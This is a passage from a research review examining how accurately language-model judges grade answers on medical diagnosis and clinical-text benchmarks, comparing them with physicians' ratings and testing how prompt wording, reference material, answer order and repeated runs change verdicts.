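| Accepted | 67 | 21 (resident did not confirm the match) |
| Rejected | 68 | 1 (resident found a match that the judge had missed) |

These ratings cover 22 of the 26 disagreements. In the other four, the resident and the judge probably chose different incorrect options, which would not affect the score.

The residents therefore confirmed 46 of 67 ratings of accepted answers, or 68.7%. Fang and colleagues report that the unconfirmed answers were mostly close to the reference diagnosis, such as an associated condition or a narrower form of the same disease. An associated condition is a different disease, so accepting it breaks the judge's rules. The narrower answers are harder to classify. If the reference is "psoriasis" and the model answers "guttate psoriasis", which is one type of it, a resident could reasonably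 tick "None of the options" because no option names that type. But nothing in the judge's prompt excludes a more specific answer, and such answers get full marks on Microsoft's scale.

The residents may therefore have been too strict in some of these cases. The paper does not report whether they received the judge's rules or how many of the 21 unconfirmed ratings were of each type. If ten of those ratings were for specific answers that deserved acceptance, the confirmation rate would be 84%.

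GPT-5-mini was also one of the seven models tested, so it might have favoured its own answers. The review showed no sign of this. Residents confirmed 7 of 10 ratings when the accepted answer was GPT-5-mini's own and 39 of 57 (68%) when it came from another model. But the sample included only five of GPT-5-mini's own accepted answers, so the review could easily have missed a modest bias.

Grading the same answers again would not have exposed the problem, because regrading does not remove errors that a judge makes consistently. When Fang and colleagues rescored 6,102 unchanged conversations, about 3% of the labels changed, and accuracy moved by at most 0.8 percentage points in any group.

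### What the review implies for reported accuracy

GPT-5-mini's own diagnoses scored 50.0% by text matching and 75.9% once the judge had graded the leftover answers. The judge therefore added 25.9 points. If only 68.7% of those additions are right, they are worth 17.8 points, and accuracy is about 68%:

50.0 + (0.687 × 25.9) = 67.8

This estimate assumes that the acceptances in the residents' sample resemble the ones that raised this score. They may not, because the residents graded answers from several models and experimental conditions, and the paper leaves unclear whether "accepted" means that the judge matched an answer to the correct option or to any option. The estimate also assumes that text matching made no mistakes. If it credited some wrong diagnoses because they were worded like the correct one, the true figure is lower. At the rate the residents found, correct answers that the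 judge missed would add only about a third of a point.

The sample is also small. Both residents graded each answer, so the 67 ratings cover only about 34 answers, and two ratings of the same answer are not independent. Treating the ratings as 34 independent observations gives a 95% interval of roughly 52% to 82% for the confirmation rate, which would put GPT-5-mini's accuracy between about 63% and 71%. That whole range is below the reported 75.9%, but it does not account for the possibility that the residents were too strict. With the more generous confirmation rate of 84%, accuracy would be about 72%.

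The same calculation suits the average of the seven models better, because the 68.7% comes from all of them together. Text matching alone gives an average of 35.0%, and the judge raises it to the published 57.0%. Keeping 68.7% of the difference gives 50.1%. Average accuracy would then fall by about 27 points when models lose the answer options, compared with 20 points in the published figures. This would strengthen the paper's main conclusion that models do worse without options.

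Comparisons between models are less reliable. Med42-8B, a small medical model, leads the general-purpose Qwen3-4B by 50.5% to 43.8%. Residents gave 10 ratings to five accepted answers from each model, and 6 of the ratings for Med42-8B and 9 of those for Qwen3-4B confirmed the answer. Applying each model's own rate would shrink the lead from 6.7 points to 0.4, though five answers per model are too few to establish that the rates really differ.

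### The effect of misleading advice also depends on scoring

Fang and colleagues also tested whether models abandon a diagnosis when someone suggests a wrong one. After the model had answered, a message attributed the same incorrect diagnosis either to several experienced clinicians or to neighbours with no medical training, and asked the model to reconsider. For MedGemma-27B, a medical model from Google, the size of the effect depends on who or what grades the final answers:

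| Scoring method | After neighbours' advice | After clinicians' advice | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text matching only | 40.7% | 14.8% | 25.9 |
| Text matching and judge | 61.8% | 25.0% | 36.8 |
| Same, keeping 68.7% of the judge's additions | 55.2% | 21.8% | 33.4 |

(That 25.9 also appears in the estimate for GPT-5-mini is a coincidence.)

The gap is smaller under text matching because that method misses correct answers with unusual wording, and there are more correct answers to miss after the neighbours' advice. Using the judge instead raises measured accuracy by 21.1 points after the neighbours' advice and by 10.2 points after the clinicians' advice. The relative gap is much more consistent, with accuracy 60% to 64% lower after the clinicians' advice than after the neighbours' advice in every row.

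The last row assumes that the judge is equally reliable in both conditions, which nobody has checked. MedGemma-27B often replaced a correct diagnosis with the one the clinicians had suggested. The suggested diagnosis was one of the answer options, so text matching could probably grade many of these answers without the judge.

All seven models were less accurate after the clinicians' advice under both scoring methods. Only the size of the drop, which readers are likely to quote, depends on the judge.

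### A check that found almost no errors

The strongest evidence for accurate judges comes from *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, which examines how a clinician's suggestions change a model's diagnoses on 61 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A clinician with at least five years' experience checked GPT-5.1 on seven judging tasks. Most were extraction tasks or other narrow ones, but two required the judge to decide whether diagnoses match:

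| Task | Items checked | Confirmation rate | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the model's final diagnosis the correct one? | 200 | 100% | 98% |
| Does a diagnosis from the clinician's list also appear in the model's list? | 500 | 95% | 99% |

The two tasks use different acceptance rules. For final diagnoses, the judge must accept synonyms and ignore qualifiers that don't change the cause of the disease, but it must not confuse a broad category with a specific subtype. For the lists, it may accept a broader category, such as "large-vessel vasculitis" for "Takayasu arteritis", an inflammation of the aorta and its branches. The judge made more false acceptances under the broader rule. This may be because broad rules are harder to apply, but the tasks also differ in other ways.

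The judge may sometimes accept a wrong diagnosis even though the confirmation rate on the sample was 100%. If about half of the 200 answers were acceptances, finding no errors among them is compatible with a true error rate of up to 3%. Even 3% is far below the 31% of ratings that went unconfirmed in *ROUNDS*.

The way the study produced final diagnoses probably made them easier to grade. The researchers kept only the responses in which the model's list of possible diseases included the correct one, then asked the model to choose the most likely disease from its list. In the paper's example, the correct diagnosis is pernicious anemia, caused by poor absorption of vitamin B12, and the model chooses aplastic anemia, a failure of the bone marrow. A judge can tell from the names alone that these are different diseases.

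A wrong choice in this set-up is usually a rival diagnosis that the model had listed separately from the correct one. In *ROUNDS*, a model that missed the exact disease could answer with a closely related disease, a complication or a subtype, and the judge and the residents disagreed over answers of this kind. GPT-5.1 may also be a better judge than GPT-5-mini. Neither judge graded the other study's material, so these two studies cannot separate the effect of the judge from that of the answers.

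### Errors in both directions on Polish medical exams

In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) made multiple-choice exam questions open-ended by removing the options. The questions cover treatment and basic medical knowledge as well as diagnosis. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a general-purpose Chinese model, decided whether each answer was correct.

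Six medical experts each graded 200 answers from four language models. They saw the reference answer and followed guidelines that matched the judge's. Fifteen of each expert's answers were controls that all six graded. The researchers removed one expert whose control grades differed from the others'. The remaining five agreed closely on the controls, with a multi-rater kappa of 0.92. Their agreement with the judge on 743 other answers was lower, at 0.649.

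Lasik and colleagues describe this as substantial agreement that still falls short of expert judgement. They do not report how many errors the judge made in each direction, but their other figures are enough to work it out. The experts accepted 220 of the 743 answers and the judge accepted 270, so chance agreement is 55.6%. A kappa of 0.649 then implies observed agreement of 84.4%, or about 116 disagreements. Since the judge accepted 50 more answers than the experts did, it must have made about 83 false acceptances and 33 false rejections:

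| | Experts: correct | Experts: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge accepts** | 187 | 83 | 270 |
| **Judge rejects** | 33 | 440 | 473 |
| **Total** | 220 | 523 | 743 |

The confirmation rate is 69%, almost the same as in *ROUNDS*. The judge's sensitivity is 85% and its specificity is 84%. Accuracy on these answers would be 36.3% by the judge's grades, compared with 29.6% by the experts' grades.

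The two confirmation rates match partly by chance, because the rate depends on how many of the answers are right, and only three in ten of the Polish answers were. If half had been right, the confirmation rate would have been 84% with the same sensitivity and specificity.

The Polish judge also rejected 15% of the answers that the experts considered correct, whereas the residents in *ROUNDS* found only one correct answer that its judge had rejected. A benchmark that used the Polish judge would overstate accuracy on average and still mark down some models unfairly.

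### What the judges and the experts disagreed about

Lasik and colleagues went on to study the kinds of answer behind such disagreements. They ran seven other judges, among them GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and picked out 74 answers on which all seven contradicted the expert. A senior physician reviewed these cases and found that the official answer to three of them conflicted with current medical knowledge. The physician labelled the remaining 71 with six recurring patterns. One answer can show several patterns, so the rows below overlap:

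| Pattern | Cases | Judges accepted, expert rejected | Judges rejected, expert accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake in unnecessary extra content | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| Valid answer to another reading of the question | 20 | 1 | 19 |
| Less specific than the reference | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| Medical term that does not exist | 14 | 12 | 2 |
| Real medical term used wrongly | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Misspelt or wrongly written term | 10 | 9 | 1 |

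The first row shows the clearest case of leniency, in which a model gave the expected answer but added an explanation that contained a mistake. The experts rejected all 14 of these answers, while the judges accepted them because the expected information was there. A correct diagnosis followed by a false statement about the disease could still mislead a patient. The *ROUNDS* judge is largely protected from this error because its prompt includes only the model's final diagnosis.

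The judges were too strict when a question became ambiguous without its answer options. Three of the original questions, for example, asked which of the listed statements was false. Without the list, the models wrote their own false statements, which is a reasonable reply to the new question. The experts tended to accept such answers, but the judges rejected them because they differed from the answer key. The converted questions are mostly at fault, as the reference diagnosis was in the case of the boy with leukemia, but these rejections still lower the models' scores.

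Neither the experts nor the judges were consistent in grading answers that were less specific than the reference, such as "acute cholecystitis" when the reference is "acute calculous cholecystitis". The questions did not define how much detail an answer needed, so each grader had to decide.

Some models mixed Polish with English or Latin to form terms that no physician uses. The experts treated these terms as signs of unreliable knowledge, while the judges usually overlooked them if the intended meaning was clear. Such errors may be less relevant elsewhere, since models answering in English probably make fewer of them. It is also debatable whether a misspelt but recognisable term should count as a wrong answer.

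Much of the evidence that the judges were too strict comes from the least typical grader, an expert whom the researchers had removed for unusual control grades. That expert supplied 28 of the 71 cases. Without those cases, the number of answers that are valid under another reading falls from 20 to 7, while all 14 cases with mistakes in extra content remain.

### How the design of a check affects its result

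The four reviews differ in ways that would change the result even if the judges were equally good:

| | Re-graded by | Choice of answers | Did the graders know the judge's verdict? | Near-misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Two residents | 70 answers that text matching could not settle, half accepted and half rejected | No | Probably common |
| *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* | One clinician | 200 final diagnoses; selection not described | Not described | Probably rare |
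| Lasik and colleagues, main check | Five experts, after one exclusion | 743 answers from four models | Not described | Included, but experts could discard unclear questions |
| Lasik and colleagues, disputed cases | One senior physician | 74 answers on which seven judges contradicted an expert | Yes, because the selection implied it | Common |

**Including easy answers raises the confirmation rate.** The *ROUNDS* judge grades only diagnoses that text matching hasn't settled, so the residents' sample left out the easiest answers. If they had re-graded a random sample of all the GPT-5-mini diagnoses that counted as correct, the confirmation rate would have been 89% (67.8 of every 75.9, by the estimate above). The check would look far more reassuring, even though the benchmark would contain the same errors. Many benchmarks send every answer to the judge, including those that repeat the reference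 word for word, so checks on them will tend to produce the higher kind of figure.

Sampling equal numbers of the judge's acceptances and rejections helps to measure the confirmation rate, because physicians then see enough of both. But the overall agreement in such a sample does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 80.7% in *ROUNDS* describes an artificial mix of verdicts, and agreement would be higher on a benchmark where the judge mostly rejects answers. A random sample lets researchers directly compare accuracy under the judge's grades with accuracy under the physicians' grades, as in the Polish study's main check, but it may contain few difficult answers if most are easy.

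**Leaving out faulty questions** can make a judge look better. The Polish experts marked the question as invalid in 167 of their 1,200 ratings, and the researchers excluded those answers. This is sensible for comparing judgements of clear questions. But unless someone also removes the faulty questions from the full benchmark, the judge will grade them there, and the kappa of 0.649 does not measure how it handles them.

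The 74 Polish cases show why graders disagree, but not how often they disagree or make mistakes, because the researchers selected the cases for disagreement. The sample leaves out mistakes that only some judges make, since all seven had to agree. It also leaves out answers that an expert and all the judges wrongly accept. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which produced the benchmark's scores, was not among the seven judges.

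**What the graders know** also matters. A physician who has seen the judge's verdict may go along with it in a close case, which would raise agreement. The residents in *ROUNDS* did not see the verdict or the correct option, so they could not defer to the judge and had no reason to favour answers that resembled the correct one. The Polish experts did see the reference answer and may have been drawn towards it, though their acceptance of alternative readings suggests that they did not always defer to it.

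The residents could match an answer to one of the listed diseases or to none of them, but they could not say that a diagnosis outside the list was reasonable for the patient. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that such answers count as incorrect. The single missed match in 68 ratings is therefore good evidence that the judge recognises diseases on the list, but it does not rule out false rejections like those the Polish experts found when a question had more than one defensible answer.

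### A judge can be accurate for one model and not for another

Physicians usually re-grade answers from only a few of the models that a benchmark ranks. *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment* shows how misleading it can be to assume that the result holds for the rest. The study did not compare diagnoses in this part. It tested four models that invent examination results for a simulated patient, such as blood counts and scan reports. GPT-4o judged whether each patient's series of results was consistent, meaning free of contradictions. Three physicians, each with more than ten years' experience, made the same judgement on a random sample of 100 instances:

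| Model that produced the results | Consistent according to GPT-4o | Consistent according to most of the physicians | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiagGym (the study's own model) | 96.9% | 95% | 2 |
| MedGemma-27B | 89.9% | 74% | 16 |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 88.8% | 54% | 35 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 92.4% | 44% | 48 |

GPT-4o accepted nearly the same share of DiagGym's outputs as the physicians did, but more than twice their share for Qwen2.5-72B. Checking only DiagGym would have missed this disagreement. GPT-4o also ranked Qwen2.5-72B second, while the physicians ranked it last. The physicians rated fewer cases than GPT-4o, but chance variation in a sample of 100 cannot explain differences of 35 or 48 points.

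GPT-4o was too generous on that question but too harsh on another, even though it was grading output from the same models. It and the physicians also scored how closely each invented result resembled the patient's real one, on a scale from 0 to 5, and GPT-4o gave all four models lower scores than the physicians did. DiagGym averaged 3.6 from GPT-4o and 4.5 from the physicians, and DeepSeek-v3 averaged 2.6 and 4.1.

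## How much do verdicts change with the wording of the grading prompt?

Each error rate in the previous section comes from a judge given one particular prompt, and a different prompt might have produced different errors. Experiments in medicine and on university exams suggest that changing the prompt's tone usually changes grades a little, while new instructions about awarding credit, or a change in what the judge can see, can change them a lot. None of these experiments graded diagnoses, so they apply to diagnostic benchmarks only indirectly. The question matters for almost the whole field because nearly all of the 134 healthcare studies reviewed by Li and colleagues relied on the prompt to shape the judge's behaviour.

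### The same rule in different words

Several parts of a grading prompt could change a verdict:

| Part of the prompt | Example | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Role | "You are an experienced physician" | The judge imitates how such a person might grade |
| Stated strictness | "You are a strict evaluator" | Doubtful answers fail more often |
| Added rules | A complication is not the same disease | The judge no longer has to decide this point itself |
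| Worked examples | "Kidney stone" for "nephrolithiasis": correct | The judge copies where the examples draw the line |
| Reasoning first | Compare cause and site, then give the verdict | The comparison influences the verdict |
| Scale | Yes or no instead of 1 to 5 | A near-miss has to become right or wrong |
| Case and reference | Include the full patient record | The judge can check whether a vague answer fits the patient |

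Changing the wording of a grading prompt can also change its rule. "Accept synonyms but reject broader categories" and "A broader category is wrong, a synonym is right" express the same rule. "Accept a broader category if the treatment is the same" expresses a different one, so the score should change. A practical test is whether a careful physician would give the same verdicts under both prompts. If so, any consistent difference between the judge's verdicts comes from the wording.

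Many of the experiments below fail this test, because the researchers changed the tone and the standard together.

### Telling the judge to be strict

In *AI-simulated clinical consultations* (Saggar, Dimitrova and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT played the patient, the doctor and the examiner in four practice paediatrics exams for medical students. The examiner read each conversation and graded the doctor. It "graded very leniently" when given no instruction about marking style, so the researchers added an instruction to grade strictly. They give no grades from before the change, so the size of the effect is unknown. The model was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is now very old.

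With the strict instruction, ExaminerGPT agreed with three clinicians about as well as they agreed with each other (an average kappa of 0.39 against 0.33). Its overall grade was lower than the middle of the three clinicians' grades in three of the four exams, and equal to it in the fourth. Saggar and colleagues write that it still tended to mark leniently, but given these overall grades, the leniency must lie in its marks for individual skills. Four conversations are too few to settle whether it marks leniently.

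A much larger experiment on computer-science exams separates the tone of a prompt from its instructions. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026) had language models grade 570 students' programming work out of 35 points. Two human graders differed by 2.61 points on average. The standard prompt described the judge as "a strict but fair teaching assistant". A harsher version called the judge "HARSH" and added instructions to award the minimum defensible score for flawed work and never to give partial credit if the code did not run correctly.

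The harsher prompt raised the average error to at least 8 points for 14 of 17 open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run). Three of the models gave almost every student zero. The harsh tone contributed little to the error. When the researchers kept the two instructions and changed only the adjective, to "strict", "rigorous" or "fair", the average error changed by 0.94 to 2.15 points (3% to 6% of the available marks) across five models, in no consistent direction. The instruction against partial credit contradicted the exam's own marking scheme, so most of the added error came from changing the marking rule.

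Commercial models were less affected. Under the full harsh prompt, the average error rose from 2.43 to 4.43 points for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and from 3.54 to 5.17 points for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

On a second exam, in machine learning, the same harsh prompt made seven of the 17 open-weight models more accurate. Most of the models had been giving too many marks on that exam, and the harsh prompt offset the error. A lenient prompt reduced GPT-5.4's average error from 4.69 to 2.69 points on the first exam, where the model had been too harsh, but raised it from 4.30 to 8.30 on the second. A demand for strictness therefore seems to lower grades in general without making the judge better at telling good work from bad, so whether it helps depends on whether the judge was too generous or too harsh before.

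The closest medical experiment is in *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making* (Baek, Hur and Kim, 2026). Four open-weight models wrote treatment advice for 16 invented patients with type 2 diabetes, then graded the advice from 0 to 100. Scores averaged 2.1 points lower with a strict prompt than with a lenient one when the judges had no scoring guide, and 6.5 points lower when they had a guide written for the patient.

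These differences are small, and tone may account for only part of them, because the prompts also set different criteria. The strict prompt required three things for full marks: an explicit reason specific to the patient, an appropriate action and a next step. The lenient prompt accepted safe, appropriate advice even if the reason was only implied, so a physician following the two prompts would also have given different scores.

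Some prompts for grading diagnoses demand strictness too. *ROUNDS* tells its judge that it is "a strict medical evaluator", yet when residents rated the diagnoses it accepted, almost a third of their ratings did not confirm the acceptance. *ROUNDS* did not test the judge without that phrase, so the phrase may have prevented further false acceptances or had no effect. *DDX-TRACE* also calls its judge strict, but gives it a scoring guide for each case and tells it not to accept a diagnosis merely because it is clinically plausible. The exam results suggest that such specific instructions matter more than the word "strict".

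### Giving the judge a medical role

Many grading prompts begin by telling the judge to act as a medical expert. *How Model Size, Temperature, and Prompt Style Affect LLM-Human Assessment Score Alignment* (Jung, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this helps. Two OpenAI models graded 21 German medical students on how well they questioned four fictional patients. Both versions of the prompt contained the same eight criteria and 1-to-5 scale, but the expert version also told the judge to act as a rater with medical expertise.

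Giving the models an expert role raised their scores, which were already higher than the average of 3.19 from two human raters. At the less random of two settings, the average rose from 3.52 to 3.80 for GPT-4o-mini, the smaller model, and from 3.29 to 3.43 for GPT-4o. The expert prompt also worsened agreement with the human raters, although the researchers had expected an improvement.

This is one of the cleaner tests of wording in medicine because the criteria and the scale stayed the same, although the expert prompt also included a short definition of clinical decision-making. The human ratings were a weak standard, since the two raters agreed only moderately with each other, and GPT-4o agreed with them about as well as they did. The result gives no reason to assume that an expert role makes a judge grade like an expert, but both models are now old and it may not hold for newer ones.

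### Added rules and worked examples

The fullest evidence on rules and examples comes from Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*. They compared six open-weight judges with clinicians at a German university hospital. The judges graded clinical documents, not diagnoses:

| Documents | Format | What the judges assessed |
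|---|---|---|
| Summaries of radiology, pathology and surgery reports | Score from 1 to 5 | Seven criteria, such as accuracy and brevity |
| Summaries of nursing notes | Score from 1 to 5, with two yes-or-no criteria | Ten criteria, including stigmatizing language |
| 35 pairs of discharge summaries, one written by a person and one by AI | Comparison | Five criteria, such as which is better organized |
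| 710 sections of AI-written letters to cancer patients | Pass or fail | Whether the section contains an error |

The baseline prompt contained the criteria as the clinicians had seen them on screen. A second prompt added detailed rules from the handbook used to train the clinicians. A third added sample judgements instead. The fourth configuration kept the baseline prompt and took the majority verdict of three judges, which brought no clear benefit.

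The clinicians' ratings stayed the same throughout, so a change in agreement must come from the judge's side. The added rules were also the ones the clinicians had learned, and should have brought the judges closer to them. In the scoring format they did the opposite:

| Format and measure | Rules added | Examples added |
|---|---|---|
| Scores: change in average error (lower is better) | Worse for all six judges, by 1.5 to 25.0 | Better for three judges, by 5.5 to 8.0; worse for one, by 1.4 |
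| Comparisons: change in accuracy | Better for one judge, by 9.6; worse for three, by 2.9 to 7.0 | Better for all six judges, with significant gains of 10.1 and 14.2 for two |
| Error detection: change in share of errors found | Better for four judges, by 7.5 to 10.2; worse for one, by 9.8 | Largest gain 16.7, largest loss 14.8 |

The table gives the changes that Pakull and colleagues report in their text, all in percentage points. For the scores, a percentage point probably means a hundredth of a point on the five-point scale, so the largest increase in error would be a quarter of a point. No prompt improved any judge's results in all three formats.

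The rules did the most harm on two criteria for the nursing summaries, "thorough" and "abstractive" (roughly, whether a summary puts its source into new words). Across all judges and prompts, the average error ranged from 0.59 to 2.19 points for "thorough" and from 0.40 to 2.39 for "abstractive". The choice of prompt hardly mattered for "comprehensible", where the error stayed between 0.26 and 0.40. On the nursing summaries, most judges were about as close to the clinicians as the clinicians were to each other, but no judge was that close overall on the report summaries with any prompt.

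Pakull and colleagues suspect that a written definition overrides the meaning a judge already attaches to a word such as "thorough", while examples refine that meaning. They did not test this. Alternatively, clinicians may have understood the handbook because of the training that came with it. Either way, a longer and more precise prompt is not necessarily better.

It is uncertain whether examples help, too. In *Use of Large Language Models for Automated Short-Answer Question Grading*, Sidali, Soret and colleagues (2026) used language models to grade 902 short answers from French medical exams. The prompts contained one to ten examples of correct answers, and the number of examples had no clear relationship to how well the judges agreed with human graders. This is weak evidence against examples because there were only 12 questions, the researchers did not vary the number of examples for the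 same question, and correct answers alone do not show a judge what separates them from incorrect ones. The study does show that an ordinary prompt with a model answer and marking guidelines can work well. Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with the majority of the human graders reached a weighted kappa of 0.88 to 0.90, compared with 0.90 to 0.92 among the human graders themselves.

### Missed errors and replaced experts

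For the letters to cancer patients, the important measure is recall, the share of major and critical errors that the judge finds. It ranged from 0.13 for Google's MedGemma-27B to 0.90 for one version of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. Both results came from the prompt with added rules, so the gap between them does not measure the effect of wording. Subtracting the reported changes gives a recall of about 0.23 for MedGemma and 0.80 for Qwen with the baseline prompt. The added rules therefore widened an already large gap by lowering MedGemma's recall and raising Qwen's.

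The Qwen judge that found 90% of the errors had the lowest overall agreement with the oncologists, because it also flagged many sections that they considered safe.

Pakull and colleagues then calculated what would happen if a judge replaced the experts. For each format they chose a combination of judge and prompt that had agreed well with the experts:

- In the scoring format, 57.2% of the ratings moved to a different category.
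- In the comparisons, the winner changed in 41.7% of pairs.
- In error detection, the judge missed 10.2% of the clinical errors.

These figures measure all the differences between a judge and the experts, and the prompt is only one cause of them. The first figure includes changes of a single point, such as from 4 to 5. The second includes ties, which the experts declared in 8.0% of comparisons and the judge never declared. The second figure is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 26.9% to 58.4%.

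Whether scores were too high or too low depended on the criterion. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, with examples in its prompt, rated the report summaries 1.31 points too high for brevity and 0.66 points too high for accuracy. It rated the nursing summaries 1.05 points too low for thoroughness. A general instruction to be stricter would probably reduce the brevity and accuracy errors but increase the thoroughness error.

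### The order of the texts and the luck of the run

When a judge compares two texts, their order is part of the prompt. Pakull and colleagues showed six judges each pair of discharge summaries in both orders. The judges reversed their choice in 17% to 34% of cases. All six agreed with the experts less often when the human-written summary came second. MedGemma's accuracy fell from 54% to 30%, while gpt-oss-120b's fell only from 50% to 48%.

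The paper also concludes that every judge favoured AI-written text. After the swap, MedGemma's choice moved to the AI-written summary in 32% of cases and to the human-written one in only 2%. The drop in accuracy suggests that the human-written summary came first before the swap and the AI-written one came first after it. If so, a judge that simply favoured the first text would produce the same pattern, which weakens the evidence.

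The overall choices are better evidence. The experts preferred the human-written summary in 84.6% of comparisons, and gpt-oss-120b preferred it in 66.3%. But random mistakes could explain part of this gap, because they move any judge's choices towards an even split.

A prompt can look better or worse by chance, so the researchers ran every judgement with three random seeds, the numbers that set a model's random choices as it writes. In error detection, the average disagreement between seeds was 6.5% for the steadiest judge, gpt-oss-120b, and 10.3% for the least steady. In the other two formats, gpt-oss-120b was among the less steady judges. Adding examples made some judges less consistent. In the comparisons, for instance, the variation in MedGemma's votes between seeds rose from 0.166 to 0.259. Benchmark designers who try two prompts once each could mistake this variation for an effect of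 wording.

### Reasoning before the verdict

Language models write from beginning to end, so an explanation can influence a verdict only if the explanation comes first. The prompt in *Beyond English benchmarks* asks for the verdict first, so the explanation can only support a verdict already chosen, unless the judge also reasons before it starts to reply.

Making a judge reason before scoring may not change its scores much, however. Baek and colleagues tried one prompt that made the judge work through five clinical checks and another that made it combine three separate assessments. Four judges each graded with and without a scoring guide. In seven of these eight combinations, neither prompt moved the average score by more than one point out of 100, and in the eighth the largest change was 2.7 points. The order of the prompt's sections explained less than 5% of the variation in scores on six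 of the seven clinical questions. On the seventh, the analysis could not separate the effect of order from random variation between runs.

Individual verdicts can change even when the average stays stable. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compared two prompts of similar meaning on ten general questions. One used the standard opening "You are an impartial judge", and the other asked for a "fair and unbiased evaluator" and added step-by-step instructions. For each question, two judges each compared the same pair of answers 20 times per prompt. In 5 of the 20 combinations of judge and question, the answer that won most often changed with the prompt. The sample is tiny, and the majority can change by chance when a judge is almost evenly split. The prompts also differed in more than phrasing, because only one had the added steps.

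With the added rules in the German audit, the version of Qwen3-235B with built-in reasoning found 62% of the clinical errors, while the version without it found 90%. The reasoning version raised fewer false alarms, so reasoning seems to have made it more cautious about reporting an error. But the two versions also differ in their training.

*Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) used language-model judges to find false or missing information in answers from medical chatbots. In one version, a single judge listed the problems. In another, copies of the judge's model critiqued the list and the judge revised it, until the critics approved or the exchange reached a set limit. The two versions used different models, so the results cannot isolate the effect of the extra review. The choice of model clearly mattered, since three judges given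 identical prompts barely agreed on what treatment the answers recommended (average kappa 0.118).

### What the judge can see

Scores can also change a great deal when the judge receives a standard to grade against. Baek and colleagues had judges grade the same diabetes advice with and without a guide listing what good advice for that patient should contain. Average scores for the seven clinical questions were all between 74 and 78 without the guide and between 27 and 66 with it. The biggest drop, from 77 to 27, was on whether the advice met the rules of South Korea's public health insurance. A judge without those rules has no sound basis for scoring this question, and the judges' scores without the guide were too high.

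The guide also made good and bad advice easier to tell apart. Without the guide, the judges scored advice from models given medical guidelines 10 to 17 points above the rest. With the guide, the gap was 20 to 72 points. Part of that increase arose because the researchers built the guide and the guidelines around the same clinical points.

The scale also changed: judges with the guide gave each required element 0, 1 or 2, and a program added up the points, while judges without it chose a single number from 0 to 100. The experiment therefore cannot show how much of the drop came from the guide and how much from the scale. Physicians did not grade the advice, so it is unclear which scores were closer to the truth, except where the judges could not have known the rules.

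Withholding the model answer had a similar but smaller effect in the computer-science exam. Without it, Google's Gemini Flash-Lite went from marking 1.78 points too low to 3.30 points too high. Habibullah and colleagues found the opposite for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which was far too harsh with the model answer and more accurate without it, perhaps because it had penalised any solution that looked different from the one provided.

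Prompts for grading diagnoses usually include the reference, but some leave out the patient's case, which a judge may need to grade a vague answer. However, adding the case could lead the judge to grade answers by the patient's findings instead of the reference. For the boy whose leukemia cells carried B-cell markers, a judge that did this would break the benchmark's rule by accepting the model's answer, even though that answer may be right.

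### What this implies for diagnoses

Few experiments, if any, appear to change only the wording of a prompt for grading diagnoses. Such an experiment would have a judge grade the same answers under differently worded prompts that state the same rule, then compare its verdicts with physicians' verdicts. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) proposes suitable small edits: typing errors, extra line breaks and synonyms. It treats a restructured prompt as a new measuring instrument that needs its own test.

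Until someone runs that experiment, we can only infer how wording affects measured diagnostic accuracy. It probably matters little when an answer is plainly right or wrong, since no reasonable wording should make a judge accept "pneumonia" for "kidney stone". Verdicts on near-misses are more likely to change, because the prompt leaves the judge more room to decide. Suppose that 20 of 100 answers are near-misses and a new wording changes the verdict on five of them. If all five changes go the same way, accuracy moves by 5 percentage points. If three go one way and two the other, it moves by only one point, even though the same number of verdicts changed.

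Grading every model with the same prompt does not guarantee a fair ranking. If model A gives 10 near-misses per 100 answers and model B gives 30, and the judge accepts them all, a new wording that makes it reject half of them would lower A's score by 5 points and B's by 15. A specialist medical model might well produce more or fewer near-misses than a general one.

A physician check also applies only to the prompt the judge used at the time. If a benchmark's designers later add a rule or an example to fix errors the physicians found, the old confirmation rate no longer describes the judge. In the German audit, the clinicians' own rules made all six judges worse at scoring, which is a reason to repeat the check even when a change looks like an obvious improvement.

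## Do repeated runs and different judge models give the same grades?

Even when the prompt stays the same, a grade can depend on the run and on the judge model. Language models generate text partly at random, so a judge may accept a borderline answer in one run and reject it in the next. Some models are consistently stricter than others. A judge may also favour answers that it or a related model wrote, a bias researchers call self-preference.

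Random variation distorts a benchmark's score much less than strictness or self-preference does. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are borderline and the judge accepts each with a probability of 50%. It will typically accept between 45 and 55 of them, which moves accuracy by about half a percentage point. With 10,000 answers and the same share of borderline ones, the typical movement shrinks to 0.16 points because more of the random variation cancels out. A more lenient judge that accepts each borderline answer with a probability of 80% raises accuracy by 3 points, and adding answers or runs won't shrink that increase. Self-preference doesn't average out either, and it distorts the ranking because it raises only some models' scores.

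### Chance between runs

*Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) measured the effects of rerunning a judge and of switching to a different one. Language models and local clinicians answered clinical questions submitted by community health workers in Rwanda. Five judges and six other clinicians then scored answers to 524 of the questions from 1 to 5 on eleven criteria, such as agreement with medical consensus and likelihood of harm. When a judge scored the same answers three times, its runs agreed closely, with an average weighted kappa (which counts large disagreements more heavily) of 0.90. Agreement was much lower between two different judges, at 0.53, and lower still between a judge and a clinician, at 0.22. Rerunning the judge also made little difference in *ROUNDS*.

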